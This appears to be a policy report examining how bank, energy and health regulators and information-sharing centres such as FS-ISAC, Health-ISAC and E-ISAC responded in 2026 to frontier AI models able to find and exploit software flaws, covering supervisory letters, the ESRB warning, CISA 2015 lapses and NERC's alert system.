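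Three days later, on 10 April, the Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group, which brings together the central bank, the finance department and the major banks, met to discuss Mythos, as Karadeglija (2026) reported for The Canadian Press. An OSFI spokesperson quoted in The Star's *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk* (2026) ruled out short-term changes to the regulator's guidelines. OSFI's email, sent less than three weeks later, explained how to apply the existing guidelines faster.

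### What supervisors told firms

| Warning | On the capability | Main requests | New compared with older guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US meeting, 7 April | No published text; reportedly that Mythos and similar models raise cyber risk | Take precautions | Unknown |
| OSFI email and bulletin, April | Mythos can find, combine and exploit flaws "at machine speed" | Patch faster; isolate systems that cannot be patched yet; rehearse AI-enabled attacks | Little |
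| APRA letter, 30 April | Mythos is an example of models that may increase cyber threats | Patch on time; educate boards; list all AI tools in use | Detailed expectations for firms' own use of AI |
| ASIC open letter, 8 May | Frontier models make sophisticated attacks easier, faster and larger | Twelve basic steps, including preparing for daily patching | Nothing, by ASIC's own account |
| UK joint statement, 15 May | Models already outdo a skilled practitioner, faster and more cheaply | Fix flaws at scale; deal with ageing systems; consider insurance | Nothing, by the authorities' own account |
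| New York letters, 21 May | Some models find and exploit flaws faster; they may soon be easier to get | Shorten patching times; press suppliers; have people check AI-written code | A list of measures for any period of heightened threat |
| HKMA circular, 2 June | Models can find and exploit unknown flaws independently | Assume faster attacks; prepare for successful ones; reconsider extra backups | A new testing framework, still in development |
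| ECB letter, 7 July | Models find flaws and write working attacks at unprecedented speed | Submit an action plan | A deadline and follow-up with each bank |

The letters contained little about the capability that firms could not have read in Anthropic's announcement. Britain's FCA, Bank of England and Treasury made the boldest claim, that frontier models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve". They gave no test result to support it and left out AISI's caveat about weakly defended networks, which a bank's security chief would want to know.

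OSFI was more helpful here because it linked to AISI's report, where a Canadian bank could see which tasks the model had completed and which it had failed. The ECB attached a longer reading list, with advice from cyber agencies in five countries, but left out AISI's test.

Supervisors also differed on whether to name the model. They usually avoid naming products, as The Next Web's *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* observed, but OSFI and APRA both named Mythos. ASIC left the name out of its letter but included it in its press release. Buch avoided the name altogether and described a long-term shift not "tied to any single tool".

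Buch's choice now looks better. Naming a product helps a security team look it up, but it can also make the danger seem limited to one company's restricted product. By the time OSFI sent its email, the comparable GPT-5.5 was already on public sale. The New York department made a related mistake on 21 May. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it told firms that these capabilities were not yet broadly available but "may become more available soon". By then, GPT-5.5 had been on sale for four weeks, with filters against misuse.

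The requests were more useful than the descriptions. Nearly every authority told firms to patch faster, watch their suppliers and practise recovering from an attack. The better letters also dealt with the side effects. OSFI warned that frequent patching can itself cause outages, and suggested isolating a vulnerable system when a patch has to wait. ASIC told firms to consider how they would identify, test and approve patches if they had to install them daily. It also explained that minor flaws now deserve more attention because an attacker can more easily combine several of them into a serious break-in.

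HKMA put more weight on responding to and recovering from successful attacks, which it expected to become more likely. It told banks without a "secure tertiary data backup", an additional protected copy of essential data, to reconsider their decision not to have one. It was also working with the banks on a framework to test whether they can respond to and recover from a real breach, and the first trial was due in late 2026. On the same day, Hong Kong's securities regulator wrote to brokers and virtual-asset platforms, stressing senior management's responsibility, according to Charltons' *New SFC Requirements for Cybersecurity to Counter AI-enabled Cyber Threats* (2026).

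The ECB gave the most detail, in an annex to Buch's letter. It suggested that banks assume intruders will get past the outer defences, write faster patching into their contracts with suppliers, and rehearse an attack that uses many unknown flaws at once. Cyberattacks can also create credit risk, since a company that hackers shut down for a month may not repay its debts. The annex said banks could consider whether their rules for accepting risk still make sense, including their "origination policies", which govern new loans.

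APRA's letter fits this group slightly awkwardly because most of it concerns firms' own use of AI, and the paragraph on Mythos looks like a late addition. APRA had examined a selection of large banks, insurers and pension trustees in late 2025, months before more than a few people had heard of Mythos. It found boards that relied too much on vendors' presentations, and systems for controlling access that had not adapted to AI agents. Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), in *APRA's AI letter*, describe the result as APRA's first published expectations specific to AI. Even so, APRA's press release stated that it was "not proposing to introduce additional requirements at this stage".

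The New York Department of Financial Services issued two letters on 21 May. One dealt with frontier AI and was narrower than the department's AI guidance of October 2024, according to Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026). The other listed what firms should do in any "heightened cybersecurity threat environment", whether the cause is a war or a new model. This second letter may remain useful after the current group of models, because when the next dangerous model arrives, the department can announce that the threat environment has changed and firms will already have the list.

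Several more authorities issued warnings over the same months. According to Crisanto and colleagues, Japan's Financial Services Agency and central bank formally requested short-term measures, and the South African Reserve Bank issued a communication about continuous monitoring and the duties of boards. The Bank of Spain asked banks to improve quality control of new software. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that in the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency covered AI-enabled attacks in its spring risk report and recommended multifactor authentication and timely patching. APRA addressed the subject again in a speech on 24 June, and in August it published a checklist for boards and executives with ASIC after a series of industry roundtables.

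The law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026) calls the ECB's letter "a material escalation of supervisory expectations", which is a fair description of the deadline. But the ECB wrote three months after Mythos Preview was announced and gave banks almost four more months, until 31 October, to produce a plan, and the repairs would take longer. By the deadline, nearly seven months had passed since the announcement, which is the upper end of AISI's estimate of how far freely downloadable models trail the leading ones.

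### The Systemic Risk Board's warning

The ECB timed its letter to coincide with a document from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. The ESRB does not supervise any bank, but EU law lets it issue formal warnings and recommendations. An authority that receives a recommendation must act on it or explain why it has not, but a warning carries no such duty.

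The ESRB's General Board, which includes the EU's central bank governors, adopted the *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) on 25 June and published it on 7 July. The board raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's press release, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

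The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) warning explains the danger more clearly than most of the letters to banks. Software makers have often had about 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it. Human experts then needed days or weeks to turn the flaw into a working attack, but a frontier model may need minutes or hours. Banks test each patch before installing it, because a bad patch can take down a payments system. If dozens of critical patches arrive together, a bank has to choose between leaving flaws open and skipping tests. Many banks could face that choice in the same week because they use the same software, so the ESRB treats it as a risk to the whole financial system.

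Much of the warning is for authorities. The ESRB wants supervisors to reflect these risks in their work, check that boards are committed to dealing with them, and use existing arrangements for testing and cooperation. It also asks for "adequate and proportionate access" to new frontier models for the EU and its member states, which no bank can arrange for itself. It worries that the single market in finance will fragment if only some countries or types of institution get access.

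The date partly explains this emphasis. On 25 June the American export directive was still in force, though Anthropic had begun to restore access by the time the warning was published. The ESRB has no power over Anthropic or the US government, so it could only raise the problem with European authorities that might negotiate.

The EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets backed the ESRB's warning the same day in ESMA's *The ESAs support ESRB warning on systemic cyber risks from frontier AI* (2026). They described DORA and the AI Act as a solid foundation but doubted that firms could keep up with the speed and scale of the new tools. In a separate statement, they called for consistent supervision across the financial sector, according to PwC's *EBA, EIOPA and ESMA call for enhanced governance and consistent supervision* (2026). The ESRB committed to reassessing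 the risk every quarter.

### Old rules for a new threat

In a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with supervisors, Crisanto and colleagues compared the responses of authorities in eleven jurisdictions. They found that the authorities had reinforced existing rules on cyber risk and operational resilience rather than writing new ones for AI.

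Supervisors have good reason to send letters rather than write new regulations, first because letters are faster. APRA sent its letter 23 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and a new regulation would have taken far longer. A rule written around Mythos Preview in April would also have needed revising by the end of the month.

The methods of defence have not changed much. Crisanto and colleagues point out that attackers still get in mainly through weak authentication and known, unpatched flaws, and that a frontier model mostly lets them do so faster and with less effort. International standards for banks and insurers already cover patching, suppliers, testing and recovery. A bank that had followed these standards properly would be reasonably well protected, and another set of rules would do little to help a bank that had not.

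The first objection is that some existing rules slow a bank's response to a flaw. These rules date from a time when banks had weeks to respond. ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) notes that financial firms must follow set procedures for changing, testing and validating their systems. These procedures keep the systems stable, but they can delay a defence against a fast attack. A supervisor who asks a bank to patch faster under the same rules may therefore be making conflicting demands. The UK authorities acknowledged this tension when they told firms to fix flaws more quickly "while mitigating the operational risks from doing so", but they did not say which should take priority.

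OSFI, APRA, ASIC, the UK authorities, HKMA and the ECB all wanted quicker patching, but none specified a number of days. A bank could therefore claim to have complied whether it cut its patching cycle from 60 days to 30 or from a week to a day. British industry guidance in June was more concrete, though it is voluntary. Crisanto and colleagues report that, under this guidance, the time for fixing flaws is expected to shrink from weeks to days and sometimes hours.

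The ESRB also concludes in its note that no fully effective framework exists for reducing this risk, because AI developers, software makers and volunteers who maintain open-source code would all have to take part. Financial rules reach most of them only through banks' contracts, if at all. In *AI & Banks* (2026), the French site ActuIA similarly complained that the ECB could demand plans and tests from its banks but could not give them access to the model that finds the flaws.

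Crisanto and colleagues accept that AI agents need some targeted additions to the rules, such as activity logs, limits on what an agent can reach and a reliable way to stop it. For outside attacks, supervisors were right to start with the existing rules, since nothing else would have been ready by May, but they didn't use those rules well enough. They could have used a letter to set a target for the most urgent patches and tell banks which tests they could shorten to meet it.

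### What supervisors cannot say in public

Some of the vagueness in these letters comes from secrecy rules, such as the US rules on confidential supervisory information. The agency owns that information, and bank staff may not share it freely. Examiners who find a serious weakness in one bank's payments system can press that bank to fix it, but they generally cannot describe the case in a letter to other banks that may run the same software.

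Supervisors work around this by pooling what they learn and removing the names. APRA did so with its findings from late 2025, and the ECB intends to do the same with the action plans. This protects individual banks but takes time. APRA's observations were several months old when it published them, and the ECB could not begin its full comparison until the plans had arrived at the end of October. Such delays are acceptable for lessons about governance but much too long for warnings about a particular flaw, which might remain secret for only a few days.

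Supervisors also have reason to be cautious because they fear alarming the public. Customers who read that their bank cannot withstand an attack may move their money, which could cause the instability the supervisor wants to prevent. ASIC assured firms that it was "not calling for panic or reactive overreach". None of the published letters ranks firms or identifies the weakest. EU law allows the ESRB to keep a warning confidential, but it decided to publish. It could use a word like "severe" partly because it was describing the whole system and no bank in particular.

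Privacy lets officials speak more freely, but it does not always last. Canadians learned of OSFI's email only after Reuters obtained a heavily redacted copy through an access-to-information request, GDN Online reported. After Reuters sent its questions, OSFI posted a public bulletin on generative and agentic AI. Its separate bulletin on frontier AI is dated April 2026 and closely matches the unredacted lines of the email, so the email probably contained little that was dangerous to publish. A small Canadian firm whose executives were not on the mailing list would have lost time to prepare, for no clear benefit.

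The Washington meeting left out many more firms. Bessent and Powell summoned only banks that regulators class as systemically important. Many of the chief executives were already in town for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, the lobby group of the largest American lenders, so the guest list was partly a matter of convenience. These banks had the biggest security teams in the industry and the best chance of getting access to the model. The meeting became public two days later, on Thursday 9 April, when Bloomberg reported it, citing unnamed sources. Banks that had not been invited could then read that the government was worried, but not what it had advised.

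Smaller firms needed the advice more than the large banks that attended. According to the ESRB's note, many costs of defence are fixed, such as security software, specialist staff and dealings with the regulator, so they weigh more heavily on small institutions. A break-in at a small firm can also spread to the large banks, because financial firms are closely connected. When the HKMA set up a task force of authorities, banks and cyber experts, it tried to limit the problem by promising to share the main findings with the rest of the industry "in a timely manner".

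## Information-sharing centres in finance, energy and health

FS-ISAC, the information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for finance, had given financial firms detailed written advice on the new models by 19 April, ten days before Canada's OSFI emailed its banks. Its member firms have run it as a non-profit since 1999. Electricity companies have E-ISAC, which also dates from 1999, and health care has Health-ISAC. These centres can reach member banks and hospitals that are too small for officials to invite to a meeting in Washington.

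### How a centre passes on a threat

In a typical report, a utility that has found an intruder's program on a server sends E-ISAC the file's signature and the network address the program was contacting. Reporting is voluntary, and the utility can ask to stay anonymous. E-ISAC's analysts add what they know from other sources and post the result on a portal for members. In urgent cases, E-ISAC sends a bulletin or holds a conference call, often within hours. Its chief executive described these arrangements to Congress in *Testimony of Michael Ball* (2025). FS-ISAC holds similar calls, and committees of its members set the cyber threat level for each region.

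The centres label what they send out under the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which tells recipients how far they may pass it on:

- **RED:** only the people who received it, such as those on a call.
- **AMBER:** the recipient's own organisation and, unless the sender forbids it, clients who need it to protect themselves.
- **GREEN:** the wider community, such as other firms in the sector, but not the public.
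- **CLEAR**, formerly **WHITE:** anyone. FS-ISAC and Health-ISAC still use the old name.

The labels are a convention with no legal force, and the centres do not always apply them consistently. The 13 August issue of Health-ISAC's weekly newsletter, *Hacking Healthcare* (2026), carries a WHITE label that allows distribution "without restriction", but it also includes a request not to forward the email. The American Hospital Association put a copy on its website. The "Action & Analysis" section of that copy contains only a note that members get it with their subscription.

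Much of the shared information doesn't need a person to read it. *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes Automated Indicator Sharing, a free exchange that the US government runs. A participant connects a server to its own security equipment, and the server receives indicators of compromise in a form the equipment can use immediately. If one organisation reports a malicious website, thousands of others can block it automatically. Companies can also use the same technology to share information among themselves and let their sector's centre pass it to the government.

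Electricity utilities have gone further by sharing data through CRISP, a programme that E-ISAC manages with the Department of Energy. National laboratories search the data for signs of intruders. According to Ball, CRISP was reporting on Volt Typhoon in October 2022, seven months before Microsoft and the US government made it public.

### Why a capability warning does not fit

CRISP could find Volt Typhoon because the hackers had left traces in a network. A new AI model leaves no such traces until someone uses it in an attack. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government's exchange defines an indicator as a technical sign that an attack is imminent or under way, or that a break-in may already have happened. Anthropic had no such signs to share on 7 April. A bank would find no matches in its records for the cryptographic hashes the company published for unpatched flaws,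 although they resemble indicators.

The centres also depend on members noticing a threat before anyone else does. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed first, followed by the partners it had chosen, and those partners were not free to share what they learned. Anthropic relaxed its confidentiality rules only in late May, according to TechTarget's *Health-ISAC*, which cites Reuters. Partners could then share threat information and good practice with outsiders at their own discretion. For the first seven weeks, a bank with access to the model may have had useful lessons for its peers but no clear right to share them.

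The centres issued their warnings as written documents. FS-ISAC first published *Sector Risk Advisory* (2026) and later replaced it with an undated update, *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery*. It covered suppliers separately in its *Executive Overview*. In health, the main warning was Health-ISAC's *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* (2026), which the centre researched with the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics. Health-ISAC followed it in July with a paper on suppliers, which Healthcare Innovation summarises in *Health-ISAC Report Warns Healthcare Leaders to Strengthen AI Supply Chain Oversight*.

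| Document | On the model | Evidence behind it | Who can read it | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS-ISAC advisory, 19 April | Names none; refers to "recent announcements" | The announcements; no test results | Anyone (WHITE) | Nine recommendations, 32 actions |
| FS-ISAC update, undated | Names none; capabilities have outpaced many firms | Experience of members with access to frontier models | Anyone, on the website | Twelve recommendations, with tighter limits |
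| FS-ISAC supplier overview, undated | Frontier AI has sped up the discovery and use of flaws | None in the public summary | Summary for anyone; full text for members | What to expect of suppliers; details for members |
| Health-ISAC bulletin, 12 May | Names Mythos Preview and describes its abilities | Anthropic's claims and AISI's tests | Anyone (WHITE) | Four findings and no actions in the public summary |
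| Health-ISAC supplier paper, 14 July | Mostly about AI inside suppliers' products | General supply-chain risks | Published as a white paper | Buying rules, contracts and monitoring |

### The advice to financial firms

FS-ISAC revised its April advisory after hearing from members that had used the models. It kept the same structure, so readers can see what changed.

| April recommendation | Main actions in April | Main changes in the update |
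|---|---|---|
| Fix known flaws | Start with systems that face the internet; end old exemptions from patching; put this ahead of product launches | None |
| Harden the perimeter | Stronger web firewalls; hidden tripwires; a deliberate delay before adopting new open-source software | Fewer remote and administrator entry points |
| Shorten patching times | "Days, not weeks"; assume that attackers will exploit every flaw | "Hours or days", depending on exposure; automate approvals where possible |
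| Know what you own | A real-time inventory of systems and suppliers | Add AI providers; find which services share the same components |
| Replace old technology | Stay within two major versions of the latest | Stay within one |
| Contain attacks | Divide up networks; plan for containment that may interrupt services | None |
| Use available AI | Sort alerts, test defences and check code | Use several models; avoid dependence on one provider |
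| Assign responsibility | Measure how fast each team patches; report to the board | Moves from eighth place to fourth; fund and staff the work to keep up the pace |
| Work together | Share threat intelligence | Share intelligence on what models can do and how attackers use them |

The update adds three recommendations, on open-source software, powerful user accounts and firms' own AI agents. FS-ISAC wants firms to give the authority to act to ordinary code, which checks permissions and carries out the action, and never to give the model a password.

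FS-ISAC had already called for patching in "days, not weeks", which was more specific than anything the supervisors published that spring. None of them named a speed for patching. FS-ISAC could be this specific because no bank has to obey it. A supervisor that wrote "days" would have to decide how to treat a bank that took two weeks, or one that patched in two days and crashed its payments system.

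The April advisory is weaker on evidence. FS-ISAC told firms that traditional assumptions about managing flaws "no longer hold", but it did not cite AISI's test results, published six days earlier. A security chief would have had little evidence in it to show a sceptical finance director. The advisory also did not name the model, but this did no harm because the advice applied equally well to GPT-5.5 a few days later.

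Some of the actions also conflict. If a bank assumes that attackers are about to exploit every flaw, it has no obvious way to choose which to fix first. FS-ISAC partly addressed this by giving more weight to internet-facing systems, and the update makes the deadline depend on exposure and risk. A bank must also delay new open-source software while installing fixes quickly, but the same release often contains both new code and fixes.

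A community bank would struggle to follow much of this list. FS-ISAC asks firms to automate the testing of every code change across all applications, but a small bank cannot change the code of software it buys. The advice to join suppliers' programmes for early access to fixes also favours large customers. Patching internet-facing systems, removing unsupported ones and finding out who can log in from outside are probably the useful steps for a small bank, and they are also the simplest on the list.

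In the update, FS-ISAC published advice based on lessons from members with access to frontier models, without naming anyone. Confidentiality rules make this hard for bank examiners to do. FS-ISAC did not identify which changes came from those members, so outsiders cannot judge how much the access contributed. Still, the centre now asks members to share what they learn about models' capabilities, whereas in April it asked only for threat intelligence in general.

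FS-ISAC was less open about suppliers. In the public summary of its overview, it tells security chiefs that they can now expect more speed, rigour and accountability from the companies they buy from, but the rest of the overview requires a member's login. This restriction is odd because a small software company that sells to banks has good reason to find out what its customers will soon demand, and it may well not belong to FS-ISAC.

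### The warnings to hospitals

Health-ISAC described the model in much more alarming terms. In its bulletin of 12 May, it called Mythos Preview's offensive abilities "unprecedented" and said the model let non-experts carry out complex attacks. It expected Chinese firms to catch up within six to twelve months, and unrestricted models to spread across the internet by mid-to-late 2026. The second forecast was in line with AISI's later estimate of how quickly freely downloadable models catch up.

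The bulletin relied on other people's evidence, mainly Anthropic's claims and AISI's tests. According to TechTarget, it reported that Mythos could complete AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI cautioned that nobody was defending the network, but this matters less to Health-ISAC's readers than to FS-ISAC's, because many small hospitals have nobody watching their networks at night.

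Health-ISAC compared Mythos to Cobalt Strike, a program that security testers use to imitate an intruder. Criminals have abused Cobalt Strike since its release in 2012, including against hospitals. Health-ISAC, Microsoft and Fortra, the company that owns the program, made real progress in seizing the criminals' internet domains only in 2023. The comparison shows how long a clean-up can take, but it fits Mythos poorly because Anthropic can close the account of someone who misuses the model, whereas a stolen copy of Cobalt Strike keeps working on the thief's computer. The comparison fits freely downloadable models much better, because their developers cannot recall them.

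The bulletin's public summary contains no actions for hospitals to take. In an interview with a trade publication, Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, was clearer about the danger than about the remedy. Health-ISAC's extract from the interview, *Mythos and Like AI Tools Raise Stakes for Healthcare Cyber*, quotes his worry about "simultaneous, multi hospital disruptions" over a large area. Ambulances are sent to the next hospital when an emergency department closes, but there may be none within reach if several close on the same night.

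The July paper recommends many actions, but most address the risks of AI products that hospitals buy rather than attacks carried out with AI. According to Healthcare Innovation, Health-ISAC advised hospitals to ask suppliers about the AI models in their products, the training data and the subcontractors, and to write incident reporting and model updates into contracts. A hospital that buys an AI tool for reading scans needs this advice, but it does little to protect the hospital's ten-year-old records system from a criminal who uses AI to break in.

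Hospitals could have used FS-ISAC's nine recommendations almost unchanged, and their WHITE label allowed anyone to pass them on. Health-ISAC had already added several of FS-ISAC's AI papers to its members' library in September 2025 (Health-ISAC, *FS-ISAC Artificial Intelligence White Paper Series*, 2025).

E-ISAC appears to have issued no public notice about frontier AI, though it may have warned utilities through its members' portal, where it releases most of its work. When Ball testified in December 2025, four months before Mythos Preview, he mentioned AI mainly as a tool that North Korean workers used to fake their identities in job interviews. By mid-May 2026 a model had disrupted AISI's simulated power plant, and a small utility outside E-ISAC had at least as much reason as a bank to want a page of plain-English advice.

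### The wall between E-ISAC and enforcement

Unlike FS-ISAC and Health-ISAC, E-ISAC is part of a regulator. It is a division of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces the grid's security standards. Ball, who heads E-ISAC, is also a senior vice president of NERC. NERC therefore keeps E-ISAC organisationally separate from its enforcement staff, and both follow a code of conduct.

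Suppose a utility discovers that an intruder came in through a flaw that NERC's standards required it to patch two months earlier. Other utilities need to hear about it that afternoon. If the report also went to the people who issue penalties, the utility's lawyers would want to read it first and might advise against sending it. Ball told Congress that the separation exists to maintain "a culture of voluntary information sharing and trust".

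Despite the wall, E-ISAC can pass on general trends, which NERC can use to improve the mandatory standards. NERC also has a separate alert system and can require utilities to report their progress in responding to some alerts.

The drawback is that a centre cannot make anyone act. If a utility reads a warning and does nothing, E-ISAC can only send another one. FS-ISAC likewise has no power to check whether a bank really patches in days. This matters less when the warning contains an indicator, because a member can block an address in minutes and has no reason not to. Voluntary advice is weakest for capability warnings, because the response may take a year and compete with product launches for staff and money.

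A bank supervisor could make up for some of this by asking banks what they have done about FS-ISAC's recommendations, which would not breach anyone's confidence because the advisory is public. But supervisors should be careful how often they ask. If members came to expect the next examination to be based on FS-ISAC's advice, they would press the centre to make it vaguer, and would probably want "days, not weeks" removed first.

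### Who belongs and what it costs

The centres measure their coverage in ways that give large members more weight. FS-ISAC's member firms hold $100 trillion in assets in more than 75 countries. Ball said E-ISAC's members cover more than 85% of North America's electricity meters. The centre serves over 1,900 member and partner organisations. Health-ISAC reports that its members account for 49% of global hospital revenue and include two-thirds of the 51 largest makers of medical devices. A big hospital chain can earn more revenue than dozens of rural hospitals combined, so the share of hospitals that belong may be well below half.

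Fees probably don't explain most of the gap. Health-ISAC charges $2,400 a year to organisations with revenue below $100 million and $10,000 to those with revenue of up to $1 billion. An older price list went up to $95,000 for the largest. Non-profits get special rates, and at one time they paid half, according to Health-ISAC's *H-ISAC Membership Offers Significant Benefits*. A hospital with revenue of $50 million would spend at most about 0.005% of it on membership. In Australia, CI-ISAC, which covers all kinds of critical infrastructure, charges its smallest members A$1,500 and plans to raise this to A$2,500 in 2027.

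Staffing is a bigger obstacle. Somebody has to read the bulletins, connect the feed of indicators to the firm's equipment and decide what to do when two warnings arrive on the same day. A hospital with three IT staff may get very little for its $2,400.

Services can depend on a member's tier. Health-ISAC gives every tier the same benefits, but FS-ISAC reserves its monthly confidential meeting of security chiefs for its upper tiers and has a separate group for community institutions. The security chiefs' meeting is a natural place for banks with access to a frontier model to compare findings, and a small bank would have to wait for a written version.

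The companies in CRISP serve more than 90% of American electricity customers, and E-ISAC passes some of the findings to other members. A federal scheme, previously funded at about $3 million a year, brings in smaller utilities, mostly cooperatives and town-owned companies. Ball asked Congress to keep funding it, partly because some of these utilities supply defence facilities in remote areas.

Gaps in membership matter less for capability warnings than for indicators. A centre has to restrict many indicators to its members, because an attacker who sees the list will change addresses. General advice on patching tells attackers nothing useful, and both FS-ISAC and Health-ISAC let anyone read their main warnings. A firm outside the centre still misses the supplier guidance, the calls and the chance to ask questions, and it can read a public warning only if it knows the warning exists.

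### The 2015 information-sharing law

American firms have shared threat information for the past decade under the protection of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act is usually called CISA 2015 and is easily confused with CISA, the cyber security agency.

The Act deals with several reasons that a company's lawyers might give for keeping quiet. The Congressional Research Service lists the main ones:

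- **Liability.** Nobody can successfully sue a company for monitoring its own systems or sharing threat information in the ways that the Act allows.
- **Antitrust.** Competitors may exchange threat information and help each other with defence. Without this rule, a room full of rival banks discussing a supplier's weaknesses could look like collusion. The Act does not permit price-fixing or boycotts, so the banks could not agree to drop the supplier together.
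- **Disclosure.** Journalists and litigants cannot use federal or state freedom-of-information laws to obtain what a company shared under the Act.

In return, companies must remove personal information before sharing. The Act also protects legal privilege and limits how regulators may use the material, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*. The limit on regulators follows the same reasoning as E-ISAC's separation from enforcement.

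Congress wrote the Act to last ten years and has since failed to agree on a long-term renewal. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) sets out the sequence:

- **1 October to 12 November 2025:** the Act lapsed for six weeks. Congress then extended it to 30 January 2026.
- **31 January to 3 February 2026:** it lapsed again. A spending law extended it to 30 September.
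- **September 2026:** another short-term funding bill moved the expiry date to 11 December.

The February extension applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to the law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, so it should also protect firms that kept sharing information during the gaps. The Act was therefore in force throughout the Mythos warnings, but in early December 2026 it was days from expiring.

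Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will accept a long renewal of the Act only with a clause to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, a demand that has little to do with cyber security. In the summer the House passed a defence bill that would extend the Act for ten years, but the Senate's version leaves the extension out, as Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to keep the extension. They argued that AI had shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, so defenders now have to share information faster.

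It is not clear how much harm the lapses did. The Congressional Research Service had warned that without the Act firms might become less willing to share and parts of the market for security services "may collapse". Nothing that severe happened. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence, had not seen "too much change", according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Ball likewise saw no immediate effect on E-ISAC. But two short lapses are limited evidence, and Daniel thought the uncertainty might have deterred organisations that had not yet begun to share, which would include many of the small firms missing from the centres.

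Daniel noticed a larger change in what the government publishes. CISA was issuing fewer alerts, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology had begun adding detail to only some of the flaws in its public database. He blamed cuts in staff and funding. The centres base much of their own output on this material, and they were losing some of it just as AI began to produce more flaws.

The Act also predates generative AI and does not mention AI. Its definition of a threat indicator includes security flaws and methods of exploiting them, so a bank that shares a flaw found by Mythos is probably protected, but one that shares its general impression of what the model can do is less clearly so. In *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), experts consulted by GAO, Congress's auditor, named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge. According to Bureaucracy Times, they also saw uncertainty over liability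 as a main reason firms hesitate to share information about AI tools.

Daniel believes the existing definitions could cover much of what firms need to share about AI, but would like Congress to add new ones, for example for attempts to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. He therefore prefers a medium-term renewal, to give legislators time to rewrite the Act. The business groups want ten years of certainty now, even if firms are still using the 2015 definitions to discuss AI models in 2030.

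## What energy and health regulators can order, ask or only advise

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) can require the companies on its register to respond to a warning, a power that information-sharing centres such as its own E-ISAC lack. The companies must confirm that they have received NERC's more serious alerts and report what they are doing about them. England's health service has a similar system for hospitals. In the United States, several agencies with narrower powers oversee hospitals, which receive many of their warnings through trade associations.

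### NERC's three alert levels

ReliabilityFirst's *NERC Alert*, a guide from one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, describes three levels.

| Level | Name | Purpose | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Industry Advisory | To inform companies of a problem | None |
| 2 | Recommendation to Industry | To recommend a specific action | Acknowledgement and report |
| 3 | Essential Action | To identify action that NERC considers essential to the grid's reliability; NERC's board must approve the alert first | Acknowledgement and report |

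Companies must reply to NERC alerts at the two higher levels, but they don't have to act on them. NERC emails the main copy to each company's compliance contact and usually sends all the copies within an hour, according to NERC's *Who else will get this alert?*. A compliance officer will meet the deadline for replying but, unlike the chief executives who received the ECB's letter, may have to persuade someone else to do the work.

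NERC also has its own labels for how alerts may be shared: public, private, sensitive and confidential. It posts only public alerts on its website. Companies may share a private alert with consultants and suppliers who need it, but must keep a sensitive one inside the company.

### The alert of May 2026

On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert about data centres' electricity use. The alert shows how the system works, although it did not concern what AI models can do.

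The problem had become obvious in July 2024, when grid equipment failed in Virginia. Nearby data centres switched to backup power to protect their machines, and the grid suddenly lost more than a gigawatt of demand. A gigawatt can power about 750,000 homes (Marshall, 2026, *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*). Nobody lost electricity that evening, but a larger sudden drop could disturb voltage and frequency across a region.

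NERC sent a Level 2 alert about large users of electricity in September 2025. The replies showed that companies generally lacked procedures for dealing with data centres, so eight months later NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level. Lee Shaver, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Marshall that this was the third Level 3 alert in NERC's history. The first, in 2023, was about preparing for winter, and the second, in 2025, was about the electronics that connect solar panels, wind turbines and batteries to the grid. NERC has never issued a Level 3 alert about cyber security.

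Transmission companies and grid operators had until 11 May to acknowledge the alert and until 3 August to report. They had to answer 33 questions about seven recommended actions, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations*. NERC recommended, for example, that they find out how fast each data centre's demand can rise or fall, install equipment that records faults, and set up direct communication with the people running the site. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) told companies they would face no penalty for leaving the actions undone. NERC promised to give an anonymised summary of the replies to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards.

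Compulsory replies show NERC how prepared the whole sector is, which most financial supervisors did not ask about in 2026. NERC learned from the first round of answers that its advice had not been enough.

NERC could use the same system for a capability warning. It could ask every utility which of its control systems an intruder can reach from the internet, how long it takes to install an urgent patch, and whether staff could run a substation by hand. It would not need to wait for an attack, since it has already issued a Level 2 alert about a general weakness, remote access to grid systems from across national borders.

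Speed would be a problem, because companies had 13 weeks to report on the May alert, while Anthropic took only nine weeks to go from the restricted Mythos Preview to a public model of the same class. NERC can send a Level 1 advisory faster, but it would not learn whether anyone had acted on it.

### No public alert on frontier AI

Public sources up to early December 2026 show no alert from NERC, FERC or the Department of Energy about the capabilities of frontier models. NERC does not post its restricted alerts, so it may have sent one.

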